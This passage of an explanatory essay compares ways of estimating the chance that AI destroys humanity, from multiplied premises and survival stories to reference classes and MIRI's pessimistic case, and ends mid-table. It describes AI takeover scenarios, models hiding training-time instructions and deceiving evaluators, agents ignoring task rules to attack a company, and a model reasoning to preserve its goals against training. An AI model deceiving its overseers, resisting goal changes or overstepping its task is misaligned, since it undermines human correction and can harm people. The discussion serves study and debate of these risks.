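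The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. Their figures multiply to 0.2%, although they put the total at 1%. These are group medians, and a product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products, so the two figures may not be inconsistent. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, so their total is low in large part because of the 2070 deadline.

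Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and pointed out that they have less of a track record on long-range questions. He also considered the sixth premise largely a moral question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead. In their scheme, humanity lives through the arrival of AI if at least one of four survival stories comes true:

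- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to coins that humanity flips in turn, stopping at the first heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. Each coin has its own chance of landing tails, which is the chance that its story fails if the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this condition with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. The castaway's chances depend partly on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first has not.

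The table gives their five sample calculations. As before, they count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction.

| Chance that the story succeeds, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
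| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** | **65.61%** |

For the alignment fan, for example, the stories fail with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 21.6%.

The paper mistakenly says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction, 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 34.39% and 99.99%, differ only about threefold. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and it puts the resulting risk at 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, because 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.

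Cappelen and colleagues conclude from their calculations that the risk is at least 5%, and that a lower estimate requires a great deal of confidence. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, this person must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working.

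Whether 75% seems high depends on how it is broken down. Two layers that each work half the time reach 75% together, and a person who gives each of the four stories only 53% gets below a 5% risk. But few people would give a technical plateau 53% over the paper's time frame of a few thousand years. Someone who shares the alignment fan's 10% and 20% for the plateaus has to give alignment and oversight together about 93% to reach the same risk. Critics of the paper have mostly disputed its case against particular stories. For example, Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, denies that the paper gives good reason to expect destructive conflict between powerful AI and humanity.

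### When the steps share a cause

The moderate optimist's 6.25% is right only if each story still has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed. Often that won't be true, because the same fact can affect several layers of safety. If governments and companies are too reckless to agree on a ban, they may also skimp on alignment and oversight. If AI systems are very good at deception, they could pass alignment tests and also fool their overseers.

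Suppose there are two kinds of world, equally likely. In the safe kind, every layer works 90% of the time, and in the dangerous kind every layer works 10% of the time. Looked at alone, each layer has a 50% chance of working, as for the moderate optimist. But the chance that all four fail is

½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ = 0.00005 + 0.32805 ≈ 33%.

That is more than five times the 6.25% found by treating the layers as independent coin tosses. Almost all of the higher figure comes from the dangerous kind of world, where each layer would probably fail whether or not the one before it had.

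Multiplication still works here if each layer's probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. When the first layer fails, the chance that the world is dangerous rises from 50% to 90%. The second layer then has only an 18% chance of working, the third 11% and the fourth 10%. Multiplying the four chances of failure (50%, 82%, 89% and 90%) gives 33% again. Using 50% for all four layers is a mistake, but an easy one to make because 50% is correct for each layer taken alone.

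Shared causes can also lower the risk. For example, an early alignment failure might frighten governments into a ban, which would make the next layer more likely to work.

### Adelstein's route to 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein gives a p(doom) of 2.6% in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He lists five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone and, like Cappelen and colleagues, judges each on the assumption that the others have failed.

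| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Risk left after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces good enough alignment | 70% | 27% |
| More advanced methods achieve alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein thinks someone will almost certainly build superintelligent agents because progress has been fast, investors have put in trillions of dollars, and companies are already making AI that carries out plans. A ban could prevent this, or the technology could stall at something like today's chatbots. This step matters little in an argument with Yudkowsky and Soares, whose thesis is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Without this step, his total would be 2.9%.

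Adelstein's main reason for optimism is that ordinary training may be enough. Developers reward AI models for responses that people like, and the models have mostly turned out friendly. Many of them write out their reasoning before answering, and he says researchers have never seen a model use that reasoning to plan a world takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares object that many different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might care about red barns, bright colours or approving looks, and nobody would know which until it became powerful enough to do something else. They point out that evolution rewarded humans for having children, yet humans invented birth control. Adelstein answers that evolution had no plan, while developers can deliberately train an AI in many kinds of situations and punish any attempt to harm people.

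If that fails, Adelstein expects researchers to try harder. They can repeatedly run an experiment on the same AI, inspect its internal workings and test whether it misbehaves when it seems to be unobserved. Weaker AI could do much of the research. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI clever enough to solve alignment is already dangerous, and that people couldn't tell whether its solution was good. Adelstein thinks that an AI could be useful before it becomes dangerous, and that checking a solution may be much easier than finding one. The two also disagree about whether methods that work on weak systems will work on strong ones.

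Adelstein puts the chance of a shutdown at 60% because he thinks AI is unlikely to go from harmless to all-powerful without a failed attempt in between. He notes that countries shut down nuclear plants after the Chernobyl accident, even though the risk was low. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that blunders will be a much weaker one, so companies may blame that particular system and carry on. They add that Covid did not lead to stricter safety rules for laboratories. Later in his essay, Adelstein calls the odds of a shutdown "around coinflip". Using 50% instead of 60% would raise his total to 3.2%.

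Finally, even a superintelligence might be unable to kill everyone. It could need experiments too large to hide, or there might be no cheap technology capable of it. John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have conquered the world from a computer terminal. The book answers that a superintelligence would use technology nobody had thought possible, as when the Aztecs first faced guns. Adelstein originally gave this step 30%, but lowered it to 20% when he learned that advanced AI models could probably run on a home computer.

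The weakest point in the chain is that Adelstein adjusts the middle figures too little for earlier failures. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working. If it fails, alignment is harder than he expected, yet he gives the advanced methods the same 70%. If those fail too, the AI may be good at hiding its aims, so people might get no clear near miss to react to. Lowering the 70% for advanced methods to 40% and the 60% for a shutdown to 30% would raise his total from 2.6% to about 9%. He does say he would not find an estimate nearer 30% "totally insane".

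### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is unreliable. His main example, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%, and he won the nomination.

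A low forecast for Trump in 2015 may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised. Silver's more specific mistake was not considering how strong a candidate Trump would be if he had already won four stages. In that case, 50% for each remaining stage would be far too low.

Yudkowsky lists two further errors. People forget that the outcome may come about in other ways, without every stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the total whatever the subject. Six stages at 80% each multiply to 26%, and twelve to 7%. *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because a correct estimate of 95% can look reckless to them. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

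The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends step-by-step estimates. He had used one to judge whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He admitted that it is hard to imagine earlier steps succeeding and then fully adjust one's beliefs, but thought the method still beats guessing the total directly. He noted that businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works fairly well.

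That example is a good argument for the arithmetic but a weaker one for applying it to AI. A business can measure what share of visitors go from each page to the next, but nobody has data on how often Carlsmith's fourth premise holds when his third does.

Carlsmith takes the objection seriously. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he answered that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also reworked his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is mild evidence that the number of steps didn't determine his answer, though he had spent so long with the six-premise version that the check was hardly independent. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters about the same worry, and their direct estimate of 1% was five times what their premises imply. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply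 to 44%, well below the 65% he gave. In both cases the stated estimate is higher than the product of the premises, as Yudkowsky predicts.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which listing many alternative routes to an event can inflate its probability. Someone who thinks of ten ways for AI to cause extinction and gives each a modest-looking 5% will get a total of 50% if no two can happen together.

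### Does the framing settle the answer?

Carlsmith's argument lists six things that must all happen for there to be a catastrophe, which makes survival look like the default. Soares and Lifland object to this framing and think it is more natural to ask what survival requires. Lifland compares the problem to a board game in which players work towards positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, that might mean the major developers have slowed down and safe AI systems prevent anyone from launching a dangerous one.

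This matters most when many companies and countries can build advanced AI. Carlsmith's premises are about whether a particular system will escape control. Lifland wants readers to ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody ever deploys a system that escapes control, which is much harder than controlling one system. Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching an ideal future depends on too much else, including misuse by people and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the work harder, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

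An estimate could depend heavily on whether it is built from steps to catastrophe or steps to survival. If catastrophe requires six steps and someone gives each a 70% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 12%. If the same person instead considers three steps required for survival and gives each 70%, the probability of catastrophe is 66%. Someone with consistent beliefs would notice the contradiction and change some of the figures, but someone who sees only one version has no reason to.

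Cappelen and colleagues' method still multiplies the probabilities of several things that must go wrong for humanity to be destroyed, although its focus on survival makes it look like the method Soares and Lifland want. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes it as reversing the usual assumption, so that one starts by assuming that humanity is destroyed and looks for things that would save it. The main change is that people who expect survival have to explain why, rather than people who expect destruction. Someone who gives every listed item only 10%, because each seems speculative, gets a one-in-a-million risk from Carlsmith's six premises and a 66% risk from the four survival stories.

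The two methods also leave out different possibilities. Carlsmith's total is a minimum for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Cappelen and colleagues' total is too high if humanity could survive in a way they haven't listed. They suggest adding a category for other survival stories, and giving it a 20% chance would cut every total in their table by a fifth.

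### Distributions in place of single figures

All these chains use one figure per step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, argues that this hides something important when people are very unsure of the figures. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The questions were close to Carlsmith's premises, but they assumed that AGI exists and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, while asking directly for the overall probability gave 23.2%.

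The author then drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method to study why humans have found no aliens. The median simulated risk was roughly 3%. The geometric mean, which gives low values much more influence than an ordinary average does, was 1.6%. About one simulation in twenty gave a risk of 50% or more.

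The median is so low because one small factor makes the whole product small, and the other factors can't raise it again because none can exceed 100%. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. With just two steps, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but the 81% raises their mean to 25%.

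The essay presents 1.6% as its best estimate and says that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The second claim may be true even if the first is wrong. Anyone who is unsure which world they live in should set their credence to the mean risk across the possible worlds. If half of those worlds have a 1% risk and half a 29% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. Someone offered the genie's wheel from the first section should compare it with 15%, even though there is an even chance that the true risk is 1%. The essay puts the mean of its simulations at perhaps 15%, not far from the original 18.7%. The two should be about the same, because the average product of independent draws equals the product of their averages.

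Adelstein gives an example of the same asymmetry. If someone who puts the risk at 1% comes to think there is a 2% chance that the right figure is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero, they should raise their estimate to 1.5%. The small chance of a high risk raises the estimate more than the larger chance of no risk lowers it.

The simulation also treats the steps as unrelated, which the essay acknowledges is a serious weakness. It might combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about controlling a rogue AI, although people who are optimistic about one tend to be optimistic about the other. Accounting for such links would raise the mean. Perhaps the most useful result is that one step accounts for most of the difference between the self-described experts' total and that of all respondents. The experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower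 humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents.

### Reference classes

An estimate can also start from how often similar things have happened. Forecasters call a set of similar cases a reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman AGI and got chances of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The average was between 0.03% and 4%, depending on how he combined them. The table gives his weighted averages over fifty years.

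| Reference class | What he measured | Average | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a far more intelligent one | Share that die out | 6.7% | Animals die out for biological reasons that may not apply to AGI |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of causing human extinction | 3.9% | No invention has ever done so |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | A faulty car is very unlike a misaligned AGI |
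| Today's AI systems | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0.07% | He extrapolated from far smaller incidents |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | Asteroids don't pursue goals |

The estimate based on past inventions depends largely on how many of them one considers threatening. Zero would be an unreasonable estimate of the risk from the next invention, even though none has caused extinction so far. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption about an unknown frequency, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* harmless inventions. This is about 6% with seven inventions on the list and 0.6% with 81.

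He also estimated the share of resources now available to humans that AGI would come to control. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with an average of 16% to 26%, well above his figures for extinction. AGI could take control of resources without causing extinction, just as humans have taken over much of the planet without wiping out most other species. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two sets of figures.

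This approach avoids the multiple-stage fallacy because it has no stages, but it leaves the forecaster free to choose the comparison. Critics call the resulting arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's example with its own favourite. Freitas-Groff accepts part of the criticism and treats his figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for specific arguments about AI. He thinks the exercise still shows what a high or low estimate depends on. People who compare AGI with the arrival of humans among other animals should be much more worried than people who compare it with an asteroid. Most of his reference classes don't support a risk of extinction above 50%.

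## Why do some people think survival is very unlikely?

Estimates above 90% come from an argument about how developers make AI and what a superintelligence would do, not from the frequency of past disasters. The best-known version is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *IABIED Book Review*, a long summary of the debate about the book, their thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky had published much of the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Earlier that year, he had announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

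The thesis leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence. In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction by Yudkowsky, Soares and four colleagues, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

### Superintelligence is within reach

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best human experts. In three days, AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch to play the board game Go better than any human, without using any human games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. AI can also do AI research, so each improvement could make the next one come sooner.

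Go is a favourable example because a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result from every game. Most sciences give slower and vaguer feedback. But AI has since solved open problems in mathematics that human experts had failed to solve, so it can exceed human ability, at least where a computer can check the answers.

Another critic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, doubts in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that language models will lead to superintelligence or that it is coming soon. One reader replied that if language models fall short, researchers will look for another method. That is probably true in the long run, but it weakens the rest of the case for pessimism, which relies heavily on flaws in today's training methods that a new method might not share. But Yudkowsky expects some version of the problem to remain, because under any method people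 would have to do their alignment work on something safer than a live, misaligned superintelligence.

### An AI can pursue a goal without having desires

Many people first object that computer programs don't want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised this objection with Yudkowsky in an unreleased recorded conversation in January 2025. His main argument, as he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he wasn't sure AI had any.

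Gowers now thinks of the debate in layers. The bottom layer consists of objections that come to mind immediately, the next of the common replies, the next of answers to those replies, and so on. He places his own earlier arguments in the bottom layer and says they would make people who had studied the subject roll their eyes. He hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's view, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. But he thinks anyone who dismisses the risk because of a bottom-layer objection should at least know the usual reply and have an answer to it.

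People who argue that an AI can pursue goals without having feelings usually cite chess. The program Stockfish presumably feels nothing, but it plays to win, and when an opponent blocks one plan it finds another. MIRI calls an AI's behaviour goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term result, whatever is or isn't going on inside the AI. Long, difficult tasks require this kind of persistence. MIRI notes that people who found ChatGPT aimless also tended to find it bad at long projects, and thinks the two observations have the same cause.

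Some people think an AI that pursues its goals persistently would be dangerous. An AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or gives it a different goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. An AI could therefore resist its makers because they were in the way, even if it had no instinct for self-preservation.

Some critics know this reply and still disagree. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that a crafty AI set on destroying humanity could undoubtedly do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much".

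The chess example doesn't show why an AI would resist being shut down. Stockfish plays to win but does nothing to stop a person from closing the program, because its goal is limited to the board. MIRI's answer is that a real-world task isn't limited in this way, so human interference becomes one more obstacle. That is plausible, but developers could also train an AI to treat an order to stop as the end of its task. Whether such training would still work in a much more capable system is a large part of the alignment problem.

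### Training doesn't determine the goals

To build a modern AI, developers start with a huge network of adjustable numbers and use an automatic procedure to change the numbers little by little until the network's behaviour scores well. They don't write goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as "grown, not crafted". Since the procedure scores only behaviour, goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

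*IABIED Book Review* gives an example from 2022 in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game called CoinRun. During training, they always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Reaching the end had earned the same reward in training as reaching the coin, and the AI had learned the wrong goal.

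Researchers can separate the two goals by building training levels with the coin in many different places. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can do the same for the situation that matters most, in which an AI could overpower its makers. If it had the wrong goal, they would not be around to correct it. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. MIRI compares safety tests to judging a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

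Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and would count the alignment problem as solved if there were any survivors at all. He thinks alignment is possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

This low standard makes his prediction harder to defend, because he has to show that alignment will be flawed enough to kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review* says that the claim sophisticated critics dispute most is that alignment is difficult. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of their premises. A critic quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that the book needs to show that current techniques *will* fail, but shows only that they *could*. The critic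 would have agreed with a book whose title claimed an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die.

MIRI argues that developers have no method for putting a particular goal into an AI, or for checking that it is there. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people can tell a good alignment proposal from a deadly one. These arguments are a strong reason not to trust current methods, but they are a reason to expect extinction only if nearly all the goals an AI might end up with would lead to it.

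### Few goals are best served by keeping people alive

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that keeping humans around would almost never be the most efficient way for a superintelligence to get what it wants. They imagine one that loves symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, but it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. If it did insist on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. People who wanted eggs ended up treating chickens in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument applies equally to an AI that values truth or beauty.

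People would also compete with the AI for land, energy and control, which is the core of Soares's case that even an indifferent AI would kill them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has similarly warned that companies building systems that set their own goals are "essentially seeding a new silicon species" that will compete with humans for resources (Oliver, 2026, *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*).

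Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners, because by the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that the law fails when one side gains more by taking over than by trading. Once people had cars, for example, they turned surplus horses into glue rather than keep them in exchange for work.

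A more serious objection is that an AI trained on human writing might care about people a little, and that could be enough for humanity to survive if the AI controlled a whole planet. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would have to care in exactly the right way. An AI with some interest in people might alter them to suit its taste, or copy their brains into a simulation and leave them there. It might give all animals nearly the same weight as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

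These examples show how easily a future could be terrible for humans, but they support a different conclusion from the book's title, because humans are still alive in several of them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect humans to survive at all. Far fewer possible futures contain flourishing people than contain some living people, and their argument that humans won't flourish is much stronger than their argument that humans won't survive.

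### A superintelligence would win a conflict

MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. They would get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects humanity to lose to them for the same reason an 11th-century army would lose to a modern one.

Yudkowsky describes one way an AI could kill everyone in *AGI Ruin*. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. These multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world in the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill them all at the same moment.

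MIRI admits that a superintelligence's fast thinking wouldn't make its experiments run equally fast, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't let anyone shop a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. But MIRI expects a superintelligence to manage with few tests by planning carefully and running simulations, as people who design space probes do. The superintelligence could also favour very small machines, since experiments with them are faster.

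Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later did. This is a fair point against those critics, but predicting a protein's shape takes only computation, whereas nobody has built anything like the factory in his story.

The premise doesn't depend on that factory, however. Without miracle technology, an AI would start the conflict at a disadvantage, because people would have almost all the weapons and power stations. Chess games start with equal forces, and even Stockfish loses if it begins with few enough pieces. The AI would therefore have to wait until people had handed over more of their weapons and power stations. MIRI thinks they will, because an AI without access to the world is little use to the companies paying for it.

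### The first serious failure is final

Yudkowsky thinks the main source of danger is that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Engineers usually learn from failure, and he thinks people would solve alignment within a century if they could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed the world.

The critic quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* objects that this assumes a sudden jump. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI gains the ability and the desire to escape almost overnight. If AI improves gradually, today's systems should resemble the next ones closely enough for researchers to learn from them.

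Yudkowsky replies that even without an overnight jump in capabilities, some problems will appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI that pretends to be aligned to deceive its makers. If deception is about halfway through the order in which problems appear, then about half of them will first appear in AIs that can already deceive. He says that "halfway" is a guess made in ignorance.

Researchers can also try to produce the dangerous behaviour early. In January 2024, Anthropic published an experiment in which an AI given secret instructions during training hid them during tests. It also reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators. Yudkowsky agrees that such experiments help, provided researchers foresee every deadly problem and their solutions still work on stronger systems. MIRI adds that the first AIs to attempt deception will be bad at it, which may lead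 people to dismiss all AI deception as harmless.

### What AI systems did in 2026

By 2026, some of this behaviour was appearing outside experiments designed to produce it. In one incident, swarms of AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Oliver, they had decided to ignore the rules of a task to finish it. Gowers found parts of the incident disturbing. The attack fits MIRI's expectation that an AI that is good at completing tasks will treat restrictions as obstacles. It is weaker evidence for strange, hidden goals, since the agents were apparently trying to finish the work people had given them.

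Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Pessimists can point out that a leading company, using current methods, built a model it couldn't trust. But OpenAI found the problem before release, as optimists expect will happen with most failures.

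The safety organisation Apollo Research reported in October that another model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. This looks like an early form of the resistance to goal changes that MIRI predicts, although the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

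None of these systems came close to taking over. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The report's conclusion is compatible with the pessimists' argument, which is about far more capable systems. It does count against the expectation that an existing model will kill everyone. It also means researchers still have time to study misbehaviour in AIs that can't yet do irreparable damage, though how much time depends on how fast the AIs' abilities improve.

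### Competition makes it hard to stop

If all this is right, the sensible course is not to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that one company holding back would not prevent others from building it. He guessed that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Companies do sometimes delay products for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

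Yudkowsky thought a safe but weak AI wouldn't help, because somebody else would build a stronger one. He thought the first group with a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one. His example was destroying all the world's graphics chips, though he said he didn't recommend it. Any AI able to do that could also kill everyone, so its makers would already need to have solved alignment.

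MIRI now wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. It also calls for an "off switch", meaning that governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a few monitored places where they could shut it down.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten thinks it is a bad one. The great powers built large nuclear arsenals before agreeing to limit them and to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A ban would require them never to build superintelligence in the first place, which the reader calls "a completely obvious non-starter".

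MIRI argues that superintelligence would be useless as a weapon. A country can decide when to fire its nuclear weapons, but MIRI compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb that kills its owner along with everyone else. Governments that believed this would have no reason to race to build it, but they would have a very strong reason if they expected it to obey them. The prospects for a ban therefore depend partly on how many officials come to accept MIRI's premises. MIRI thinks a ban is achievable, and its estimate of over 90% assumes there isn't one.

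### Why some people stop at 30% and others pass 90%

Many researchers accept much of this argument but give far lower probabilities of extinction. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team for aligning superintelligence and admitted that its existing techniques would not work on AI much smarter than people. The next month Jan Leike, who co-led the team, put the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe somewhere between 10% and 90%. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, guessed "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when an interviewer asked him about extinction, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

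Some people are nearly certain that humanity won't survive, even though they also say that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want. MIRI explains this by comparing it to a lottery, where you can be almost sure that your ticket will lose without knowing the winning number. Similarly, MIRI thinks most of the goals an AI could end up with would be fatal to humanity.

The comparison works only if training picks goals more or less at random. Most possible strings of a hundred letters are gibberish, yet language models nearly always write readable sentences, because training selects for them. Counting the bad possibilities doesn't establish how likely they are. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can see sentences but not goals, so training can select directly only for the sentences. The disagreement is about how far good behaviour in training narrows down the motives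 behind it, and nobody has been able to test that on a system smarter than people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that survival requires many things to go right. Developers must choose a safe goal, get it into the AI, make it last as the AI grows more capable, and do all this before a careless competitor builds a different AI. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, humanity's chance of survival would be about 6%. But Yudkowsky himself has criticized multiplying the probabilities of stages, and his criticism could also apply here. Developers who had managed the first two steps would probably understand AI well enough to have better than even odds on the others.

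The ways of failing are also linked, which strengthens the pessimists' case. If people understand AI systems poorly, for instance, safety tests, monitoring and the use of weaker AI to align stronger AI could all fail together.

Even so, the chance that every safeguard fails exceeds 90% only if the safeguards are very weak. Suppose there are four, and each has a 5% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is then about 81%. For that to exceed 90%, each safeguard's chance of working must be below about 2.6%.

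People can also find the argument persuasive without being sure it is sound. Someone might think a superintelligence would cause extinction with 95% probability if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. If they give the argument a 40% chance of being right, their overall estimate is 41%. If they give it 20%, their estimate is 23%. Doubts like these can produce most of the range between 10% and 50%, even among people who can't say which premise is false.

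Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field, so their policy could be right even if their prediction is much too confident. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book, arguing that nobody can be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised the book, answered that he also expects humanity to make serious mistakes, but would rather try many approaches than stake everything on a halt.

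### Extinction without a rebellious AI

Even if the whole argument about misaligned goals is wrong, other dangers remain. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

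They ask whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, who. This gives five classes, and they illustrate each with a story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over most jobs, and later political power. Farmland becomes less profitable than solar panels, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically. A small border violation grows into a world war that human leaders can't stop. |
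| Institutions | A robotics company at war with its own government releases deadly germs, keeping the vaccine for its staff and as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails. |
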